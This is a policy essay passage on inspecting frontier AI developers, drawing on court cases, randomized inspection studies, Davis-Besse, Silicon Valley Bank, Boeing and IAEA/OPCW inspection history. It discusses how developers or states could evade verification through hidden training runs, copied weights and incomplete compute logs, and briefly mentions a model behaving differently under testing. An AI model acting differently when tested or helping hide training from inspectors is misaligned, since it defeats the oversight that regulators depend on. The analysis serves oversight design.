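Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the home. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to company premises. While investigating road-building contracts, French officials had raided 56 companies at once and seized several thousand documents without a judge's permission. The court found a violation because French law gave the investigators very wide powers and too few safeguards. It accepted, however, that states might have more freedom to enter offices than homes.

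Inspections in Europe don't always require a prior warrant. *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) concerned surprise inspections of the German railway company in a competition case. The EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could inspect without a judge's advance approval because EU courts could fully review its decision afterwards, on both the facts and the law. Before the first inspection, however, the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion involving a subsidiary. The court annulled the two later inspection decisions because this briefing had let officials look for evidence outside the subject of their visit. An AI inspector sent to check cybersecurity would likewise have to avoid searching for copyright violations.

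The AI Act doesn't let the Commission enter model developers' premises, but *Deutsche Bahn* suggests that legislators could add that power without requiring a warrant for each inspection. Companies questioned by officials would have slightly more protection than in America. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but not an admission that it broke the law.

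### How the United States admitted chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override the Constitution, so Congress had to make these visits comply with the Fourth Amendment, which it did in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

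Under the Act, US officials first ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and must tell the judge how the inspectors selected the plant. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Inspectors can't examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it. An owner can sue the US government for compensation if an international inspector's actions amount to a taking of property, which could include the loss of a trade secret.

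Bullock and colleagues thought officials were unlikely to use this Act itself to oversee AI, but Congress could copy much of its procedure for an AI treaty. Congress would have to drop the ban on research data, since training logs are research data. It might also reconsider the criminal standard for challenge inspections. That standard is probably stricter than the Constitution requires, because *Barlow's* allows an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a violation. Under the criminal standard, US officials would have to show a judge probable cause using whatever evidence the accusing country was willing to share, and a country that had learned of a secret training run through espionage might not want to share much.

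## Do inspectors make other industries safer?

Even if an inspection law survives every court challenge, it does no good unless inspections change what companies do. The effect of inspections is hard to judge because regulators tend to visit the companies that worry them, so inspected companies look worse than others whether or not the visits help. But some regulators have chosen companies at random, which lets researchers measure the effect.

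### Workplaces chosen by chance

California's workplace-safety agency inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). It found no evidence that the inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business.

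The study was not quite an experiment. According to the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn firms to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, and the department rated the causal evidence as moderate.

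A federal program that chose which workplaces to inspect by lottery gives a cleaner test. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the research, gives a more cautious estimate from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, in which an inspection cut serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over about four years. That result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 4% is probably too low, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Each inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one.

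More inspections don't always achieve much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspection at some plants by adding visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it suspected most up to ten times. Using a model, the researchers estimated that these chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. A regulator could visit every frontier AI developer because there are so few, but its inspectors would still have to choose which models and logs to examine, and they would choose badly without some information of their own.

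These studies also measure common harms, whereas AI catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to detect a 9% fall across half a dozen developers. The workplace results make it likely that inspections improve everyday safety practices, but it is a further assumption that better practices prevent rare disasters.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the polluter

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. Auditors need a certificate, can lose it for false reports and may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were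 probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery and paid the auditors a flat fee from a common pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

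Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed emissions below the legal limit. The gap was wider for particulates. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news article about the experiment, reports that 59% of plants broke the limit, but standard audits found only 7% of plants doing so. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants that didn't choose or pay it. The false readings therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, which hiring more honest auditors would not have changed.

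The plants responded by polluting less, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or the loss of its electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for a plant slightly over the limit. Accurate reports reduced pollution mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

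Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much independent pay would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. However, they saw accuracy jump when the bonuses began. Gujarat made random assignment official policy in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

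AI auditing in the United States is starting out much like the old Gujarat system, since developers choose their own auditors under both the September accord and the July FRONTIER text. The bill relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence, but Gujarat's auditors already faced that threat when 29% of readings were false passes. An American audit firm with a public reputation might behave better than a small Indian one with hardly any supervision, and Duflo and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to other sectors. Still, people who expect the same incentives to work better for AI should probably have to show why.

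Lawmakers could copy the reform fairly directly. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign auditors by lottery, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is in one way easier than measuring a chimney twice, because a saved copy of a model doesn't change between visits. It is much harder to re-check a judgement that a company's managers take safety seriously. A lottery also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas few organisations can audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

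### Resident inspectors and the hole at Davis-Besse

Some regulators keep their own staff on site, as the SAFE AI Act would do at AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They visit the control room, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers about safety concerns, according to the NRC. They also walk around without an escort and fetch documents themselves, according to an early NRC report to Congress. To keep inspectors from growing too close to the plant, the NRC moves them after at most seven years, discourages them from socialising with plant staff and makes them disclose earlier relationships.

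In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking through cracked tubes and eating away the metal for at least four years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

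GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditor of federal agencies, shows that the inspectors had plenty of access. They knew the plant was losing more water than before, rust was collecting in its air filters, and workers kept having to clean boric acid off the air coolers, 28 times in under three years. The plant's owner said it had shown one inspector photographs of rust and acid on the lid in 2000. He didn't remember them, but told GAO he wouldn't have thought them important at the time.

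Inspectors didn't know what the rust meant, and specialists who might have known didn't get the information. The NRC considered the owner a good performer, so it inspected the plant less, and for long periods it had no senior engineer responsible for the plant. The NRC's leakage limit was also falsely reassuring. It allowed up to 1 gallon a minute from unknown sources, but the crack beside the hole was leaking an estimated 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that. Work orders were misleading too, because they recorded the lid as cleaned when staff hadn't finished the job.

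By late 2001 the NRC had good reason to suspect cracks, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them. It drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year, then agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to issue the order, and they could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. They relied partly on a risk estimate that GAO's consultants found badly flawed, and even that estimate was above the level of risk the agency normally accepted. The NRC later calculated that the lid might have held for another 2 to 13 months.

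### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Large American banks also have examiners on site. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the banks, says there are dozens at regional banks and hundreds at the largest. Examiners read internal risk reports, meet senior managers and draw on the work of the bank's own auditors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rotates its lead examiners at large banks every five years, according to GAO (2019). The Federal Reserve has a similar rule. In 2024, GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had none for the managers who oversee its examinations of large banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. In 2019, GAO also reported that the Comptroller's examiners didn't have to record key discussions with bankers, even ones that might lead them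 to drop a case.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve (2023) found that the bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings from examiners when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Officials had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and they were too slow to make it fix the weaknesses they did find.

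A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had been assertive enough but had focused on processes instead of the risks that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 warnings partly supports this. Only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, while many of the rest were about computer security and data management. But the six liquidity warnings did address one of the risks that led to the failure, and examiners issued them in November 2021, 16 months before the collapse. The interest rate warning came a year later, which left little time to act.

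Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank, which failed before they finished, according to bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The Federal Reserve had also raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed that supervision of the bank by at least three years. When the fast-growing bank crossed the threshold, the new supervisory team had no plan ready. A fixed compute threshold in an AI law could delay oversight in the same way.

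The review has limits because Federal Reserve employees wrote it in under seven weeks, though none of them had directly supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) also acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight. Post-mortems are also a biased sample, because nobody writes one about an accident that an inspector prevented. Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank are therefore examples of how on-site inspection fails, and they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

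### Boeing's employees checked for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own employees do many safety checks on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised them. The arrangement had a respectable record. Accidents on US airlines' large jets killed only one passenger in the decade to March 2019. It also gave the FAA expertise it would have struggled to hire.

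Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

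The FAA could have kept the approval of MCAS, but its officials didn't understand the software well enough to see why they should. An AI regulator with few experts would likewise be tempted to accept tests that a developer's staff had designed and run. It would need enough expertise to recognise which tests it should not delegate.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Inspection worked best in Gujarat, where an auditor could compare a reading with a legal limit. Frontier AI has few such limits, and developers write many of their own danger thresholds. Inspectors could begin with questions that already have clear answers, such as whether staff ran the tests the company promised or whether its logs account for all its computing. These checks would be useful but could miss serious problems. At Davis-Besse, a leak well below the limit came from a crack that nearly destroyed the reactor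 lid. AI inspectors would therefore need permission to investigate anything odd, even when the developer had broken no rule.

Resident evaluators would also need to know what counts as odd. One who noticed that a model behaved differently in tests might dismiss it, as the nuclear inspectors dismissed the rust, unless someone more specialised saw the raw data. Rotation would make the shortage of such specialists worse. Evaluators who moved from one AI company to its rival would also take knowledge of the first company's methods with them, which is hardly a problem at nuclear plants. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, which would protect independence but leave even fewer people available.

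Giving officials the power to act on findings, as the latest federal bills would, may not be enough. The NRC had the power to close a reactor and the Federal Reserve had the power to discipline a bank, but officials at both hesitated because they thought they needed more proof. An AI law could reduce that hesitation by stating how much evidence justifies a temporary halt and making the halt automatic if the developer can't answer a serious warning by a fixed date.

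## What happened when nuclear and chemical inspectors asked for more than they were offered?

Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Reserve were slow to use powers they already had. International inspectors have a more basic problem, because the country they want to inspect can keep them out. Most of the evidence on how such disputes go comes from two treaties, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT, in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the IAEA. Under both treaties, inspectors mostly visit sites that a country has declared, but there is also a procedure for seeking more access.

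### Counting what a country declares

Most NPT countries' agreements with the IAEA follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A country lists its nuclear material, keeps accounts for each part of each plant and reports every change. Inspectors check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse, by working out how much material is missing:

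material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 110 kg left, so if inspectors measure only 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That needs explaining if the measurements are accurate to within 1 kg, but may be measurement error if they are accurate only to within 5 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors also use cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

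In a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors may read the plant's records and visit only the "strategic points" agreed in advance. The country gets at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive plants and a week's notice for others, although the IAEA can make some visits unannounced. This system can detect a country taking material from a declared plant, but it is poorly suited to finding a secret one.

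Paragraph 73 of the template allows a special inspection if the IAEA considers a country's information "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The inspection can cover additional records and places, but paragraph 77 requires the IAEA to first consult the country and get its agreement to the additional access. A dispute can go to arbitration, but the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries, can act faster by declaring the access "essential and urgent" and calling on the country to grant it without delay. The agreement doesn't let inspectors force their way in, but the Board can report the country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA can't verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons.

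### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted IAEA inspections before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors reported no diversion of its declared material. They visited declared buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons program in other buildings there and elsewhere in the country.

After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its weapons-usable material and called for immediate inspections, according to the IAEA's bulletin. Iraq still obstructed the inspectors. In June 1991, soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it wouldn't give back documents about the weapons program, but the team eventually left with them. The inspectors uncovered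 most of the program, but they were backed by a united Security Council, economic sanctions and the armies that had just defeated Iraq, and few later inspectors have had similar support.

In February 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared locations. The IAEA soon carried out one special inspection and requested another.

### Romania agreed and North Korea refused

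The first request came from the country itself, when Romania's new government told the IAEA in April 1992 that it had discovered secret experiments by the former Communist regime and asked for a special inspection. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992) reports that inspectors confirmed the experiments, which had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. A bomb needs 8 kg, about 80,000 times as much. The IAEA's Board reported the breach to the Security Council for information only and thanked the government for disclosing it. Romania's leaders had little to lose from an inspection because they were exposing their predecessors.

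North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had extracted once, in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel. Extracting plutonium leaves radioactive waste whose composition reflects the fuel's history. Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the waste, and by July they had found that the samples didn't match North Korea's account.

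Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste that inspectors hadn't seen. The samples couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Inspectors therefore wanted to find the rest of the waste. In September 1992 two officials visited a building near the extraction plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw military equipment inside. But satellite pictures supplied by another country, taken during construction, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Blix noted that its layout closely resembled that of a waste site his staff knew at Tuwaitha, in Iraq.

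The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how the agency spent months asking for an informal visit to the two sites, which Blix thought North Korea would find easier to accept. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested access under the special inspection clause. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on a third party's information. Blix replied that calling a site military didn't exempt it, and offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets.

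On 25 February the Board declared the access essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply, and in June the country suspended its withdrawal.

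The inspection never took place. According to an IAEA fact sheet, North Korea hastily unloaded its reactor in May 1994 in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program, under IAEA monitoring, in return for help with new power reactors. Seventeen rounds of technical talks failed to settle the original dispute. In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. It left the NPT the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

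Ordinary sampling exposed a false declaration within months. The special inspection request then turned a technical discrepancy into a public breach, which helped bring about an eight-year freeze. But the inspectors never got the samples they sought, and North Korea obtained a promise of new reactors in the bargaining that followed its refusal. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they could withstand the consequences of refusing.

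### Making wider access routine

The cases of Iraq and North Korea persuaded many governments that inspectors should be able to look beyond declared material without first causing a crisis. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and fuel research that involves no nuclear material.

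The IAEA can then ask for "complementary access" to check these declarations or look for undeclared activity. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, but can give two hours or less if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Requests for access have become routine, so a country can let inspectors in without appearing to answer an accusation.

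A country can ask for managed access, meaning limits on inspectors that protect unrelated secrets. For example, it could cover the machines at an enrichment plant while inspectors swab the floor around them. The limits must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion about whether the place contains undeclared nuclear activity.

Managed access also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating, and that a cheating country would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If an honest country would refuse 30% of the time to protect its military secrets, a refusal should raise their estimate to 43%. If managed access reduces honest refusals to 5%, a refusal should raise their estimate to 82%. An inspection law that gives honest developers fewer reasons to refuse would have the same benefit.

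### Why the IAEA never made a formal demand in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The IAEA later judged that it was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Chaim Braun of Stanford University wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 2011 that Syrian workers demolished the remains, filled the reactor pit with sand and put up a new building on top. Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the IAEA investigated that explanation and rejected it. Syria also refused access to three related sites.

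According to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Washington urged Yukiya Amano, who then led the IAEA, to request a special inspection, but he didn't. Braun gives two reasons for the agency's reluctance. Special inspections would lose credibility as a tool if inspectors found little, and finding a lot could cause political trouble in Syria and harm its peace talks with Israel. Since these reasons cover almost any result, they could justify never requesting a special inspection.

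In June 2011 the Board instead referred Syria directly to the Security Council, by a vote of 17 to 6, according to Antara News. Russia and China, which could both veto Council action, opposed the referral, and the Council took no action. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought the agency had weakened its own case. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, he argued that a Syrian refusal of a special inspection "would have lent much more substance to the referral".

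The Moscow Times (2014) reported that in September 2014 the IAEA still couldn't assess what the three other sites were for. Syria didn't let inspectors take samples there until 2024, when they found uranium particles at one of the sites. The particles had survived for more than 16 years, giving inspectors a second chance they might not have had with another kind of evidence.

The IAEA's power to demand special inspections may have had more influence than its two requests for them suggest. The Washington Institute notes that the agency could have demanded them in South Korea and Libya but got the access it needed without doing so. Perhaps those governments cooperated partly because they knew a formal demand could follow. By 2011, though, the agency hadn't made such a demand for 18 years, and the last one had led to an international crisis. A long gap like this makes a new demand look more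 like an accusation.

### Inspection and war in Iran

Iran has accepted, restricted and refused access at different times. It kept an enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. From 2003 to 2006 it followed the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and it did so again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

The 2015 deal set a timetable for disputes over undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, an eight-member commission had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to comply. Critics thought 24 days would be long enough to hide small-scale work. Supporters replied that uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean up. The fixed deadline at least stopped consultations from lasting months, as they had in North Korea.

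By June 2025 Iran had spent years failing to explain man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, according to UN News (2025). On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still hasn't inspected the plant and doesn't know exactly where it is.

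Several attempts to restore access have failed. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections (UN News, *Nuclear watchdog chief announces breakthrough on Iran monitoring*, 2025). That November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran said the resolution had nullified the agreement, according to Iran International. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Inspections were a key part of the interim deal to end that war, but in June Iran insisted that they would begin only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

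The latest IAEA report, from 13 November 2026, describes a serious gap in monitoring Iran. Before the 2025 war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They haven't been able to for 17 months. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". At the end of the month Iran's nuclear chief again rejected demands for inspections, as ANI reported in *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks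 Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit, but can't discuss them while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also fears leaks, citing an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports its ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would blame the victim. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Iran was withholding explanations well before the bombing. Still, a government that expects an inspector's report to help its enemies choose targets has a reason to refuse even if it has nothing to hide. The fear of leaks also has some basis, since UN inspections in Iraq involved spying. The threats make Iran's refusal harder to interpret than North Korea's was in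 1993.

### A chemical inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected violator's consent matters much less. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection and must give the target at least 12 hours' notice before its inspectors arrive. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 countries, vote within 12 hours of receiving the request to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

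The target has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate the inspection perimeter and use managed access inside it. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them in, so the inspection might begin five days after the first warning. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor the exits and check vehicles that leave.

| | Special inspection | Complementary access | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
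| Who requests it | The IAEA | The IAEA | Another member country |
| Notice | No fixed period; consultation comes first | Usually 24 hours; two hours or less within a site already under inspection | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| If the country objects | The Board can call the access essential and urgent | The country may sometimes offer samples from nearby instead | The inspection proceeds unless 31 Council members stop it |
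| Use | Requested for Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993 | Regular | Never |

No country has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Syria is strong evidence that the threat of one doesn't always deter cheating, though perhaps it sometimes does. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but the OPCW spent years questioning whether the declaration was complete, and its investigators blamed Syrian forces for later chemical attacks. Even then, other countries relied on special missions and negotiations instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

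Governments rarely explain why they haven't asked for an inspection, but they have several plausible reasons. A country that makes a request must accuse another by name, and may have to reveal how its spies learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the target can claim innocence. The target might also retaliate with a request of its own. The US law that implements the treaty weakened the procedure further by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Other countries could cite this as a precedent.

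The voting rule for challenge inspections favours inspectors more than the IAEA's does, yet no government has requested such an inspection. Who has to make the request therefore seems to matter more than how easily others can block it. IAEA staff can ask for complementary access as part of their normal work, whereas a government that requests a challenge inspection starts a diplomatic dispute. An AI treaty that relied on governments to accuse each other would probably have the same problem.

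### What happens after a refusal?

Other countries can learn something from a refusal, but they still have to decide how to respond. Iraq gave way when the Security Council was united and had an army nearby. Syria could wait because the Council was divided over it. Military force hasn't reliably restored access. In Iran, it ended inspections at the sites that mattered most. In Syria, Israel used force before the agency had an opportunity to establish the facts, according to the IAEA Board's 2011 resolution. A useful penalty needs to hurt the country that refuses while leaving it able and willing to let inspectors back in.

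Belfield proposes a penalty of this kind for AI under a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. A country that refused inspectors would lose future supplies but could regain them by cooperating. The threat would be weaker against a country that already had enough chips or could make its own. To enforce it, the countries that control the supply would have to give up sales.

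A national law would avoid much of this difficulty. A developer that turned away American inspectors would face a court order and fines, and it couldn't end its obligations by giving three months' notice. Courts can compel access, which a divided Security Council often can't do, so the nuclear and chemical record is a stronger warning about an AI treaty than about domestic inspections.

### Is compute like plutonium?

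Model weights are a poor match for nuclear material because someone can copy them and leave the original in place. A stocktake could reveal that 8 kg of plutonium was missing from a store, but it would not reveal that weights had been copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or could be sent abroad over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour.

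Compute is a better match because it depends on large, expensive equipment. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive item he examined on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. Discussing North Korea, Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Similarly, an AI inspector would have a better chance of finding the data centre than the model it produced.

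But the comparison with nuclear waste fails once the work is finished. Inspectors in 1992 could test North Korea's account of what it had done in 1990 because the material itself held the evidence. A chip keeps no lasting record of what it computed, so AI inspectors would depend on the developer's logs. Even 12 hours' notice would be far too long unless inspectors already held copies or digital fingerprints of those logs. Monitoring the exits wouldn't help much either.

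Accounting for compute would also have to be very precise. A training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. A company with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours available each year, so an accounting error of 0.8% could hide the run. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plutonium plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Cameras and seals help there because the material has to be physically moved, whereas a secret training run can use the same racks as a declared one.

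The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, while better algorithms keep shrinking the training run that inspectors have to find. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that major algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. If efficiency tripled each year, the company's accounts would have to be accurate to within about 0.1% after two years. Missing chip-hours also wouldn't reveal what the chips had been doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which is a much better clue to what the uranium is for.

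Managed access would also need changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover its equipment and log off its computers before inspectors come in. Chemical inspectors can accept this because much of their evidence is in pipes, tanks and soil, but AI inspectors would find most of theirs on the computers. The convention's rule on samples is a better model. A country can limit the analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals, so inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. Similarly, an AI inspector could run an agreed program that checks a developer's logs and reports only whether any training run exceeded a limit. The result would be reliable only if the inspector had another way to check that the logs were complete.

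## How could international inspectors check an AI program?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer may train a model with more than 10^26 operations unless it passes agreed safety tests during training. Each government would want proof that the other was complying, because it would fall behind if it kept its word while its rival cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into four questions. Did developers do the work they declared? Did that work follow the rule? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the country have chips that nobody declared? Inspectors need strong checks on all four, because a cheater would exploit the weakest one.

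Inspectors would also face a better-funded opponent than a domestic regulator does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Companies train in huge data centres because that is cheapest, but a state could accept a slower, more expensive method that was easier to hide. The paper suggests that checks should make a violation at least a hundred times slower.

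### Declaring and counting the chips

Each country would first declare its data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of chips against the declared serial numbers, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that countries could set up a chip registry and on-site counts within a year, since neither needs new technology. However, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which is politically difficult. Moving the chips to a few sites, where companies could still own and use them, would help.

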